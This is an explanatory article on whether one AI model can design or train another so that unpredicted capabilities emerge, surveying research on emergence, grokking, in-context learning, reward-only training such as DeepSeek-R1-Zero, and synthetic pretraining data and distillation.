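# Using one AI system to design or train another so that new capabilities emerge

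## What emergence means, and what it would be to build a model for it

Developers can use one AI system, the *designer model*, to help train, edit or build another, the *target model*. The designer model may write the text that the target model learns from, score its answers, invent its exercises, propose its internal layout or even run the whole training job. This raises the questions of whether a target model can gain capabilities that nobody put into it directly, and whether a designer model could bring that about on purpose. The answers affect how far AI can improve AI and whether people would foresee the results.

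Most current AI systems are neural networks, which perform long chains of simple arithmetic using adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. A large model has many billions of them. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes on a signal that depends on the total. Training sets the weights automatically. It starts from random values, then repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) uses the example of a network trained to recognise cats. The network can recognise cats it has never seen, but no single neuron contains this ability, and in general nobody can translate it into a set of rules. Havlík calls this "creation without understanding", and admits that the phrase exaggerates a little.

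A language model is trained in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. Its error, called the loss, is low when it gave a high probability to the token that came next. Then, in post-training, developers train the model on examples of good answers or use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, and a program, a person or another model gives each one a score called a reward. Training then adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

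Pretraining loss falls so regularly with more weights, data and computing power ("compute") that researchers can forecast it by fitting curves known as scaling laws. It is much harder to forecast what a model with a given loss will be able to do, and capabilities that are hard to predict in this way are often called "emergent".

### Three meanings of one word

In the most widely used definition, from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* by Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the curve of the smaller models' scores. Three-digit addition is a common example. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), reports that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of such sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with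 175 billion got 80%. Failure in a large model also did not rule out success in a larger one. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its makers suspected its architecture was the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without the architectural change they had suggested.

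Wei and colleagues add that the threshold for an ability is not fixed, since better training data may let a smaller model acquire it. This is perhaps the most useful remark in the paper for anyone who hopes to design a target model.

Other researchers use "emergent" for any ability a model has without being directly trained for it, whether or not the ability appeared suddenly. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites claims of this sort about legal reasoning, analogy and a grasp of numbers.

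Suddenness and lack of direct training can each occur without the other. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, trained a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) only on a puzzle in which each output bit depends on three of sixteen input bits. The loss stayed on long plateaus and then dropped in sharp steps, even though the model was trained directly on the task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, show the reverse, a predictable ability without direct training. They took weak models that scored at chance on a task and trained them on examples of it. This allowed success to begin in weaker models, and more examples moved the starting point further. By extrapolating back to almost no examples, they estimated when a model that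 had only seen a few examples in its prompt would begin to succeed. In some cases they estimated this correctly from models with a quarter of the necessary compute. The abilities were already known to exist in larger models, so the study tested the method but did not forecast anything new.

Krakauer and colleagues want a stricter meaning, taken from the study of complex systems. A system shows emergence in this sense when it reorganises so that a short description in new terms predicts its behaviour without the lower-level details. For example, an engineer who models water in a pipe needs its pressure and total mass, but can ignore the position of every molecule. The change need not be abrupt. A neural network would qualify if it came to use compact internal descriptions of its subject to produce its answers. One candidate is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on sequences of legal moves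 in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the network, but a later analysis described that representation as a large bag of heuristics, and Krakauer and colleagues consider the evidence that the network relies on it to be weak.

They also doubt that the word suits trained systems in many cases. Quartz generates a voltage under pressure although nobody designed or selected it to do so, whereas a language model learns structure from a vast body of human text. If extensive training has in effect programmed a behaviour into the network, they would hardly call that behaviour emergent. Havlík disagrees. He counts an ability as emergent if it belongs to the network as a whole and nobody can derive it from the individual neurons. His standard seems too easy to meet to be useful, since almost everything a network learns would count as emergent, including the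 ability of a network trained on cats to recognise cats.

For studying what AI-designed training can produce, the practical definition combines two of these ideas. An emergent capability is one that nobody directly trained for and that nobody predicted from smaller or earlier models. When a capability meets only one of these conditions, it helps to say which. The complex-systems meaning adds a further requirement, and researchers have tested few reported abilities against it.

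### Are the jumps real?

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the celebrated jumps come from the way researchers keep score. Suppose that a test counts an answer as right only if every token in it matches. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and the answer has *L* tokens, then

accuracy ≈ *p*^*L*

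The formula treats errors on different tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues concede is untrue, but it gives roughly the right shape. For an answer of 30 tokens it yields these values:

| Accuracy per token | Whole answer correct | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 6 |
| 90% | 4% | 3 |
| 95% | 21% | 1.5 |
| 99% | 74% | 0.3 |

The model improves steadily as its per-token accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, and a count of wrong tokens would show this. Over the same range, its exact-match score rises from 4% to 74%, which looks on a chart like a new ability emerging.

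Schaeffer and colleagues supported the arithmetic with data. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures, exact match and all-or-nothing multiple choice. The apparent jumps in the performance of Google's LaMDA models disappeared when the researchers rescored the tasks with the Brier score, which gives credit for the probability placed on the right option. They also produced an apparent emergent ability in small image networks by counting a reconstructed picture as a success only when its error fell below a chosen cutoff. They claimed that some reported cases of emergence were mirages, but did not rule out real emergence.

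Critics replied that a smoother measure can hide something real. Berti and colleagues give the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 has one token wrong, so it scores as nearly right on a count of wrong tokens, though it is off by 7,000. Some jumps still appear under smooth measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that scores on two multiple-choice exams stayed flat until pretraining loss fell below a certain level, then rose sharply. It reports the same turning point for accuracy, the Brier score and the probability of the correct choice.

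Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reply in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that a sudden leap can appear because researchers usually train only one model at each size. They trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The runs at each size differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that could not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but someone who trained one model per size would see a leap where the result happened to switch from failure to success. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any one token of the answer.

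They could not afford to pretrain a large model dozens of times. Instead, they made 80 copies of a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, reset the final layers of each to random values, and trained the copies further on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. With 5% exam questions, most copies scored near zero. With 10%, they split into two groups, and above 20%, all 80 scored around the level of guessing or better. This is weaker evidence than the addition runs because the groups differed mainly in whether the copies had relearned to give a valid multiple-choice answer at all.

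Baherwani and colleagues looked for the cause inside the network. They used ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, an open family of models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. On a simple test of continuing a repeated string, the ability appeared abruptly and at different times in different runs, and in some of the smaller models it never appeared. It emerged at the same time as a change in the network's attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens the network uses to predict the next one. When the researchers copied the new patterns into the version saved just before the jump, it recovered most of the missing performance. The models are tiny by current standards and the tasks are narrow, but the researchers intervened on the mechanism itself, and this would not have improved performance if the jump were a scoring artefact.

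Sun and Wang analysed several thousand models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks, according to Berti and colleagues. This need not contradict the seed experiments, since an average over many models can rise smoothly while individual runs jump. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others, and that nobody can yet say in general which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in the mechanism. That seems right, and it means a steep benchmark curve alone is poor evidence that anything new has appeared.

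### Aiming at what nobody predicted

Building a model for emergence sounds like a contradiction, because emergent capabilities are by definition neither trained for nor predicted. If a designer model trains its target to prove theorems, theorem proving doesn't count as emergent, and neither does any capability the designer correctly forecasts.

The contradiction goes away if we distinguish aiming at a named capability from aiming at conditions in which some capability will appear. A dean who hires good mathematicians and leaves them alone expects new theorems, though she could not list them. Similarly, a designer model might set up varied data, a demanding reward or a stream of harder tasks so that the target acquires abilities that are not in the specification. (A process that kept this up indefinitely would be open-ended, which is a much stronger requirement.) The experiments of Zhao and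 colleagues show part of this on a small scale. A larger share of exam questions raised the odds of success without determining which runs would succeed. But the experimenters had named the ability beforehand, so they showed influence over the odds of acquiring it, not the emergence of an unnamed ability.

Anyone looking for a capability they have not specified in advance needs a way to recognise it. The tests have to cover abilities that the training did not reward, and the finding has to be robust. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, treats a claim of emergence as stronger when it holds across different metrics, prompts and slices of data, and when interventions inside the network support it.

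Whether a capability is "unpredicted" also depends on who is predicting. Snell and colleagues' method forecast some capabilities that would otherwise have been surprises, and a designer model with better forecasting tools than its human supervisors have might expect a capability that its supervisors don't.

### Four possible outcomes

Whether a capability surprised anyone is separate from how much the target gained. A scale of four outcomes is useful for measuring the gain.

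The lowest is copying, where the target reproduces what the designer model's outputs already show. This happens in distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. The next is elicitation, where training makes the target do reliably what it could already do but rarely did. A model that solved a problem once in fifty attempts may solve it nearly every time after training. A test with one attempt per problem will make this look like a new ability, so a fair comparison gives the model many attempts per problem before the training as well.

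The next level up is a new combination of known skills. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study this in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, using simulated experts who write about invented people and places. One expert might know which town a person was born in, and another which country that town is in. Neither expert knows which country the person was born in, but a model trained on both experts' writing can, under the right conditions, work it out by combining the two facts.

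The highest outcome is an ability that exceeds the designer's. Abreu and colleagues formally define transcendence as the case where a model trained on several sources earns a higher average reward on the test than the best single source. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a transformer on transcripts of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the data. If many players make different mistakes, a model that picks its most probable move takes something like a majority vote, and the mistakes cancel. Abreu and colleagues got the same effect with 100 simulated experts who each knew a fifth of the facts and erred independently on the rest. The model trained on their writing answered over 80% of queries correctly. The right answers were already in the data, so a target that outscores its designer may still have learned nothing new to the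 world. Errors would cancel less with a single designer model, since it tends to repeat its own.

### What a designer can set

The designer's most far-reaching choice is the training data, including which texts or examples the target sees, in what proportions, and whether a person or a model wrote them. The designer can also set the reward, by writing the scoring rule or by judging the target's outputs itself. It can also invent the tasks and decide their order, which researchers call the curriculum.

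A designer model can also choose the network's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its parts, and the learning rule by which errors change the weights. Baherwani and colleagues found that more attention heads, the units that compute attention patterns, made their synthetic tasks easier to learn. When they biased the network towards the correct pattern on the bit puzzle, it learned smoothly and almost at once. A designer model could also write some or all of the target's weights directly, without the usual training. Or it could run the whole process as an agent, a model that uses tools and acts over many steps. It would then choose the data and the method, start the runs, read the results and decide what to try next.

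## How a designer can set conditions under which capabilities emerge

Most of what researchers know about producing emergence on purpose comes from experiments in which people chose the conditions. Sometimes they were trying to produce a particular ability, and sometimes the result surprised them. The experiments show which settings matter, how finely they need tuning, and the resources needed to test one.

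### Grokking

The best-understood case is a small network that learns addition modulo 113, in which numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, like the hours on a clock. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. Experimenters train the network on some of the 12,769 possible addition problems and test it on the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input doesn't show that 8 comes after 7.

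The network can get every training equation right by memorising it, but this doesn't help it solve equations it hasn't seen. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found that small transformers sometimes memorise first and learn the general rule much later. They called this late improvement "grokking". In their most dramatic run, on division modulo 97, the network got nearly all the training equations right in under 1,000 steps but took close to a million to do as well on the rest. Anyone who stopped the run at 50,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

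Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the sums modulo 113 and found that it turns each number into an angle. Imagine a dial with 113 marks. If a hand moves 100 marks and then another 20, it passes the top and stops at 7. For each candidate answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b*, the network in effect computes

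cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

This reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. The network does the calculation for five different values of *k*, which correspond to hands turning at different speeds, and adds the results. The five waves reinforce each other at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. Removing these five frequencies from the network's output reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly.

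For its first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised. It then gradually built the dial method until about pass 9,400, but its test score stayed flat. The score rose sharply only over the next 4,600 passes, as the network lost the memorised answers.

Weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, was the main cause of this change. A weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the error. The dial method gets the training sums right with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so weight decay favours it. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or a similar pressure. But it isn't necessary in every set-up, since Power and colleagues' million-step run used none.

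The amount of data matters for a related reason. According to *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), memorising requires larger weights as the training set grows, while the general method requires the same weights however many examples there are. Above some critical size, the general method therefore needs smaller weights than memorising does. This implies that a network that has already grokked should go back to memorising if it is trained further on a small enough dataset. Few theories of emergence have predicted something new, but the researchers predicted this reversal, which they call "ungrokking", and then found it near the critical size.

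Near the minimum amount of training data, small changes in the amount have large effects. Power and colleagues measured this on a harder table, which combines rearrangements of five objects. When 25–30% of the table was used for training, removing one percentage point increased the typical training time needed to generalise by 40–50%. According to *Omnigrok* (2022), halving weight decay should double that time, but this rule broke down at both extremes.

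Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, show how narrow the useful range can be. They trained a four-layer network on a fifth of the sums modulo 97, with three random seeds at each level of weight decay:

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Average wait after memorising |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | Memorised only |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 steps |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 steps |
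| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,000 steps |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,000 steps |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 | Failed to memorise |

The best weight decay was half a value at which the network could not learn even its training sums. It didn't carry over to a transformer with a different optimiser (the procedure that turns errors into weight changes), which did best with weight decay 5,000 times stronger. The settings also interacted. One activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's total input into its output, was four times faster than a common alternative under one combination of settings and failed in every run under another. A designer model that tuned one setting at a time could easily miss the combinations under which the capability emerges.

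### Data that produces learning from examples

In the grokking experiments, researchers trained models directly on the task. *In-context learning*, the ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt with no change to the weights, is closer to what a designer of emergence would want. Large language models acquired it although nobody had built their training around it. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) suspected that the statistics of language were responsible, and tested this in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* by building artificial data with the same statistics.

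The training data consisted of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each sequence showed a transformer eight characters with their labels, followed by a ninth character to label. A given character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could succeed by storing the labels in its weights. In some sequences, called "bursty", the ninth character had already appeared three times among the eight, so the model could also find the label by looking back. Words in ordinary text are similarly bursty, in that a rare name may be absent from a thousand pages and then occur ten times on one.

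To test for in-context learning, the researchers used characters that the model had never seen and randomly labeled them 0 or 1, so the model could learn the right labels only from the examples in the sequence. Models passed this test when their training data was bursty rather than evenly scattered and also contained many rarely seen characters. Neither property was enough alone. Performance improved as the number of character types rose from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800.

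The models that learned from context tended not to remember the labels they had trained on. Up to this point every character had been equally common overall, and the researchers found that they could get both abilities by changing this. They made the frequency of each character proportional to

1/*rank*^*α*

where the most common character has rank 1, the next has rank 2 and so on. When *α* was 0, all the characters were equally common and the model learned only from context. When *α* was high, a few characters dominated and the model relied on memory. At *α* = 1 it did both, remembering the common characters and learning new ones from examples. Word frequencies in many natural languages follow roughly the same curve.

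Chan and colleagues expected the main result, because they had named the ability and guessed its causes beforehand. They were surprised, however, that in-context learning became stronger when they made the characters harder to recognise by including more varied handwriting. This hampered memorisation more than it hampered looking back at earlier examples. The architecture also mattered, since older recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, never beat chance on the same data.

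The ability can also disappear. In some of these runs, the models first learned from context and later shifted towards memory. In later work that Berti and colleagues review, researchers traced the loss to a competing strategy that uses some of the same internal mechanisms. They made in-context learning last by ensuring that the final item exactly matched an earlier example. Another study in the review found that repeating relevant items made the ability appear two to four times sooner. A designer model could therefore influence whether an ability appears, when it appears and how long it lasts.

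### Data with no human content

Chan and colleagues used training data that copied the statistics of language but still consisted of human handwriting. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, asked whether a model could learn something useful from data with no human content. They used elementary cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of states, and a rule assigns one of two outcomes to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Some quickly fill the row with a single state or settle into a repeating pattern. Others produce patterns that look random, and a few produce intricate structures between order and randomness.

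For each rule they selected, the researchers trained a separate model, based on OpenAI's GPT-2, to predict the rule's behaviour. They then froze each model's inner layers and trained only new input and output layers on other tasks. Two of the tasks were puzzles in which coloured shapes change on a grid, and the third was to predict moves from strong players' chess games. Models trained on more complex rules generally learned the puzzles faster and predicted chess moves more accurately. Models trained on some of the most chaotic rules did poorly, probably because those rules had too little pattern to learn.

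Zhang and colleagues had expected complexity to help, but they were surprised that the models used the history of the row, since the current state alone is enough to work out the next one. Models trained on complex rules paid more attention to earlier states, and the researchers think this may have carried over to the new tasks. They did not test whether the benefit would disappear if the models stopped using earlier states, so the evidence is correlational.

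The suggestion that creating intelligence may need only exposure to complexity goes well beyond the evidence. Nearly all the models solved the puzzles eventually, so the puzzle scores measure how quickly a model learned, not whether it gained an ability that others lacked. The chess games also came from people. The experiment supports the narrower claim that practice on meaningless patterns can make later learning easier.

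Research on language models has found a similar effect. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained models on artificial languages, such as strings of matching brackets, before training them on ordinary text. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed a third fewer training tokens to reach the same loss as a model trained only on ordinary text. This is useful, but again the model learned faster something it would have learned anyway.

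### Rewarding only the right answer

Besides choosing data and training settings, a designer can set a reward and leave the method open. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025. DeepSeek started from a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and gave it no worked examples of reasoning. The model produced a group of answers to each question. A program rewarded answers with the correct final result and gave a further reward for placing the reasoning and the answer between the required markers, but neither reward depended on how the model reasoned.

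The model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% with one attempt per problem. When the researchers took the most common answer from many attempts, the score reached 86.7%. The responses also grew much longer, and the model increasingly rechecked its steps, identified mistakes and tried other approaches. In one response, it stopped to reconsider its method, and the company called this an "aha moment" in its report.

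The higher AIME score does not count as emergent, however large it is, because the designers rewarded correct mathematics. They did not directly reward long or self-correcting reasoning, and they presented it as something that had developed by itself.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, dispute that the behaviour was new. They sampled answers from DeepSeek-V3-Base and found that it already questioned its own work before this training. They also traced some of the extra length to the training formula, which divided the penalty for a wrong answer by the number of tokens in it. A long wrong answer therefore received a weaker penalty per token than a short one, which pushed the model towards longer wrong answers.

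Their objection is convincing about self-correction. Training made it much more frequent and probably more useful, but this elicited an existing ability rather than creating a new one. The objection doesn't explain the AIME result, because a model that occasionally rechecks its work is still far from solving most of the exam. A separate dispute is whether such training also lets a model solve problems that the base model could not solve in many attempts.

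A designer model can use a reward alone to produce a whole style of reasoning in a target model if the target already has traces of that style. Choosing the pretrained model is therefore as much a part of the design as choosing the reward.

### Forecasting what will appear

Testing conditions one by one would take much less compute if small training runs could show what a large one will do. Snell and colleagues can forecast emergence from weaker models, but only up to about four times the compute those models used. They also compared two versions of an open model, OpenLLaMA, and found that abilities emerged earlier in the one pretrained on better data, which hints that designers can bring abilities on sooner by improving the data.

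Other researchers forecast a larger model's test scores in two stages. They estimate its pretraining loss from its compute, then estimate the scores from that loss. Berti and colleagues report that one such method's forecasts came within about 5% of actual performance for a model with 7 billion parameters and about 10% for one with 13 billion.

The second stage can fail badly when the training data changes. Elhady and colleagues, whose work Berti and colleagues also describe, continued training Meta's Llama 2 in Basque. They trained one version only on Basque and the other on a mixture with 20% English. The two became almost equally good at predicting Basque text, so a designer model that compared only their loss on that text would have found little difference. But the version with English gained eight percentage points on Basque multiple-choice tests between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while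 the other never made a similar gain. Without English, the model had lost most of its in-context learning within the first 2,000 steps. Including English for only the first tenth of training was enough to restore the later gains.

A result from Gu and colleagues (2025) is more useful to a designer, because it predicts where a jump will occur as the data mixture changes. They mixed a small set of texts dense with facts into a large body of web text. Below a certain proportion, the model learned almost none of the facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. Above it, learning took off. Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity, and training spends it wherever it reduces the loss most. Rare facts lose out to general web text until they are common enough or the model is large enough. The minimum frequency at which a model with *M* parameters learns a fact follows

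*f* ∝ 1/*M*^(*α*+1)

where *α* describes how quickly the loss on web text falls as models grow. Since *α* is positive, a model twice as large can learn facts that are a little less than half as common. The prediction held for facts from Wikipedia across several families of open models.

Researchers can also look for signs of emerging capabilities during a training run. Li and colleagues (2025) studied the pretraining of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model that sends each token through a few of its many specialised parts. They report a form of grokking in which scores on mathematics, code and other tests kept rising long after the loss had levelled off. Meanwhile, similar inputs began to follow more similar routes through the network, and measures of these routes correlated closely with the test scores. A designer model could use such measures to avoid stopping training too early, but not to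 predict when the improvement will come. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for their much simpler network.

Havlík thinks the limit is close to fundamental. He compares neural networks to the weather, where tiny differences grow into large ones, and cites a finding that changing one starting weight by about one part in ten billion can alter a run as much as replacing all the starting weights. This is a good reason not to expect exact forecasts for single runs, but a weaker argument against forecasting the odds of success. Forecasters can estimate average rainfall even though they can't say whether it will rain on a given day next year. Similarly, in the addition experiments of Zhao, Qin and colleagues, the share of successful runs rose smoothly with size.

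A more serious limitation is that all these methods need a test for the ability they forecast, so they can only forecast abilities that someone has already thought of.

### What a designer model could search, and what a trial costs

A designer model could reasonably vary the amount of data, its repetition and burstiness, the frequency of rare items, and the mix of sources. It could also vary weight decay, training length and the reward rule. People have changed each of these and seen abilities appear, strengthen or vanish. The complexity of artificial data is a more speculative choice, since the evidence so far is mainly about how quickly models learn afterward.

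The smallest trials take very little computing time. One of Manir and Rupa's grokking runs took 611 seconds on a laptop's graphics processor (GPU). At that rate, trying seven levels of weight decay with three seeds each would take about three and a half hours. A designer model needs to try several seeds because it would discard some good settings if it tried each only once. In one set of five runs that differed only in seed, three networks grokked within 32,000 steps of memorising, one took 210,000 and one never did.

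In-context learning takes more computing power to study, even though Chan and colleagues used a transformer with fewer than a million parameters. They trained it for 500,000 steps per run on 16 cores of Google's AI chips, and repeated most conditions three or five times. Zhang and colleagues used 12 Nvidia H100 data-centre GPUs for their work on cellular automata.

At the scale of a useful language model, a single trial takes a great deal of compute. DeepSeek later reported that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs, which is some 600,000 times the GPU time of the laptop run, on much faster hardware. That figure excludes pretraining the base model, which took far more compute. No designer model would have enough compute for thousands of such trials, so it would have to search with small models and apply the best settings to large ones. This works only if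 the settings transfer, and copying them directly can fail badly, since the best weight decay differed 5,000-fold between two tiny networks trained on the same sums.

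## Training data written by another model

A designer model can write training data without access to the target's weights or training code, because the target learns from the text as it would from any other. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes such synthetic data as standard in training language models and lists several recent models whose developers used hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens in pretraining.

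### From seeds to a training set

The process starts with seeds (tasks, questions or documents), from which the generating model writes a large amount of text. A filter then discards text that is wrong, badly formatted or too easy, and a deduplication step removes near-copies. Developers also remove anything that overlaps with the test questions, since the target model could otherwise score well from memory. They then train the target model on the remaining text and test it.

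Self-Instruct, published by Wang and colleagues in 2022, set the pattern for using model-written data in post-training. They started with a pool of 175 tasks written by people, showed GPT-3 a few at a time and had it write new ones. They added each new task to the pool unless it closely resembled an existing one, then repeated the process. This produced about 52,000 tasks, and GPT-3 followed instructions much better after training on them.

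Filters have since become more elaborate. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a Stanford doctoral thesis, describes s1K, a set of 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. Researchers collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources and had Google's Gemini write the reasoning and solution for each. Removing failed requests left 54,116 questions, and removing badly formatted ones left 51,581. The researchers then dropped every question that either of two Qwen2.5 models could already solve, the larger of which, with 32 billion parameters, was the model they planned to train. From the remaining 24,496, they repeatedly picked a field at random and then a question from it, favouring those with long reasoning.

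Training on s1K took seven GPU-hours and raised the target's score on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, from 26.7% to 50.0%. Training on 1,000 randomly chosen questions from the pool gave 36.7%. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3% but took 394 GPU-hours. The exam has 30 problems, so the full set beat s1K by one problem. s1K beat the random set by four problems, and the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 3 to 27 percentage points. Filtering probably helped, but how much is uncertain.

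### Rewriting the web

Pretraining requires a large amount of text. Microsoft's phi models, which first appeared in 2023, made it common to pretrain on textbook-style material written by another model. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports that Phi-4's developers later argued that this material particularly helps reasoning, but acknowledged that it can leave a model with weaker factual knowledge.

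Kang and colleagues compared such textbooks with rephrased web pages by training more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model rewrote unfiltered web pages as clear, encyclopedia-like prose or as questions and answers, and also wrote textbook chapters from keywords. With larger amounts of training data, a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on textbooks alone was notably worse. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. The best share of textbooks was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale.

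Niklaus and colleagues found that a much higher share of rephrased text worked best. They used small models to turn web pages into mathematics problems, tables, tutorials and FAQs, then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on a mixture of these and ordinary web pages. Its average score on 12 benchmarks peaked at 16.8 when 60–80% of the tokens were rephrased, compared with 13.8 for the best web dataset alone.

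The studies probably reached conflicting results because they measured different things. Kang and colleagues measured how well the target predicted ordinary text, while many of the benchmarks in Niklaus and colleagues' study consist of questions about facts or a passage. Rewriting web pages as questions and answers gives the target practice in the test's format, which Niklaus and colleagues warn is different from improving the data in general. Their table format raised the score on one reading test by almost 19 points but lowered it on a test of common sense. A designer model that optimised only the average score would miss this loss.

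The designer model doesn't have to be large. Niklaus and colleagues trained targets with up to 6.2 billion parameters and found that a designer with 1 billion worked about as well as one with 27 billion. Kang and colleagues found that a designer with 8 billion parameters beat one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion was no better than the one with 8 billion. A weak designer can help a stronger target here because the facts come from the web pages, and the designer only puts them in a form that is easier to learn.

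The variety of the text can matter more than how well it follows instructions. When Niklaus and colleagues asked two models to write mathematics problems, every output they examined from Qwen 3 had the required problem and solution, but 115 of 1,000 began with identical text, a repetitiveness they call "template collapse". Only 68% of SmolLM2's outputs had complete solutions, but its most common opening appeared just three times, and target models trained on its data performed better.

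Rephrasing is most useful where good text is scarce. In *From Data to Device* (2026), researchers rewrote 84 billion tokens of low-quality German web text, and a model trained only on the result performed about as well as models trained on text that was better to begin with. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that, with 32 rewrites of each document, a small model learned as much from 200 million real tokens as it would otherwise have learned from about 300 million. These are gains in the speed and efficiency of learning, and none of the studies identifies a capability that a larger amount of ordinary text could not have produced.

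### Writing new documents from old ones

Rephrasing usually relies on a generator that others have already trained on a lot of outside data. Yang tests whether a model can improve its own pretraining without such a generator, using a method called *synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*.

First, a program finds pairs of related documents in the training data, such as a scientific paper and the code that implements it, and discards near-copies. Next, a model already pretrained on that data learns to write the second document of each pair from the first. Finally, this model writes new documents from existing ones, and a new model trains on the real and synthetic text together. In one example, the model wrote an essay about espresso machines and beans from a forum post comparing coffee houses in San Diego.

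Yang's explanation is that related documents share an underlying concept *c*. The probability of writing document *d*₂ after seeing *d*₁ is then

P(*d*₂ | *d*₁) = Σ P(*d*₂ | *c*) P(*c* | *d*₁)

where the sum covers all possible concepts. To write a suitable second document, the model has to infer the concept behind the first. Ordinary pretraining treats documents as separate, so it gives the model no direct practice at this.

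In the largest test, a 6-billion-parameter model was trained on a trillion tokens. When the training data was 50 billion tokens of real text repeated 20 times, the model averaged 58.3% on six question-answering tests. Adding synthetic documents raised this by 1.3 percentage points, and replacing the repetition with far more real text raised it by 2.3, so the synthetic documents provided a little over half the benefit of the extra real data. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the corresponding gains were 0.8 and 1.7 points.

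The gains are modest, and the comparison counts only the tokens used in the final training, not the compute needed to pair and write documents. The method also used a small outside model to find the pairs. About 6.5% of the new documents contained factual errors, compared with 1.8% of the real ones. Still, the result demonstrates fairly cleanly that a model can get more out of a fixed body of text by rewriting it. All the information was already in the original documents or the pairing model.

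The best share of synthetic text also varied with the size of the target:

| Synthetic text | What researchers measured | Best share found |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased web pages (Kang and colleagues) | Loss on ordinary text | About 30% |
| Structured rewrites (Niklaus and colleagues) | 12 benchmarks | 60–80% |
| New documents, 3-billion-parameter target (Yang) | Loss and question answering | About 12.5% |
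| New documents, 6-billion-parameter target (Yang) | Loss and question answering | About 25% |

For the larger target, 25% was the highest share Yang tried, so the true optimum may be higher.

### Distillation

In distillation, developers who can see the full output probabilities of the source model, called the teacher, can train the target to match them. At each position in a text, the loss is

*L* = −Σ *q*(*v*) log *p*(*v*)

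where *q*(*v*) is the probability the teacher gives to token *v*, *p*(*v*) is the target's probability for the same token, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose that the teacher expects "The cat sat on the" to continue with "mat" 60% of the time, "sofa" 30% and "roof" 10%. A single position teaches the target all three figures.

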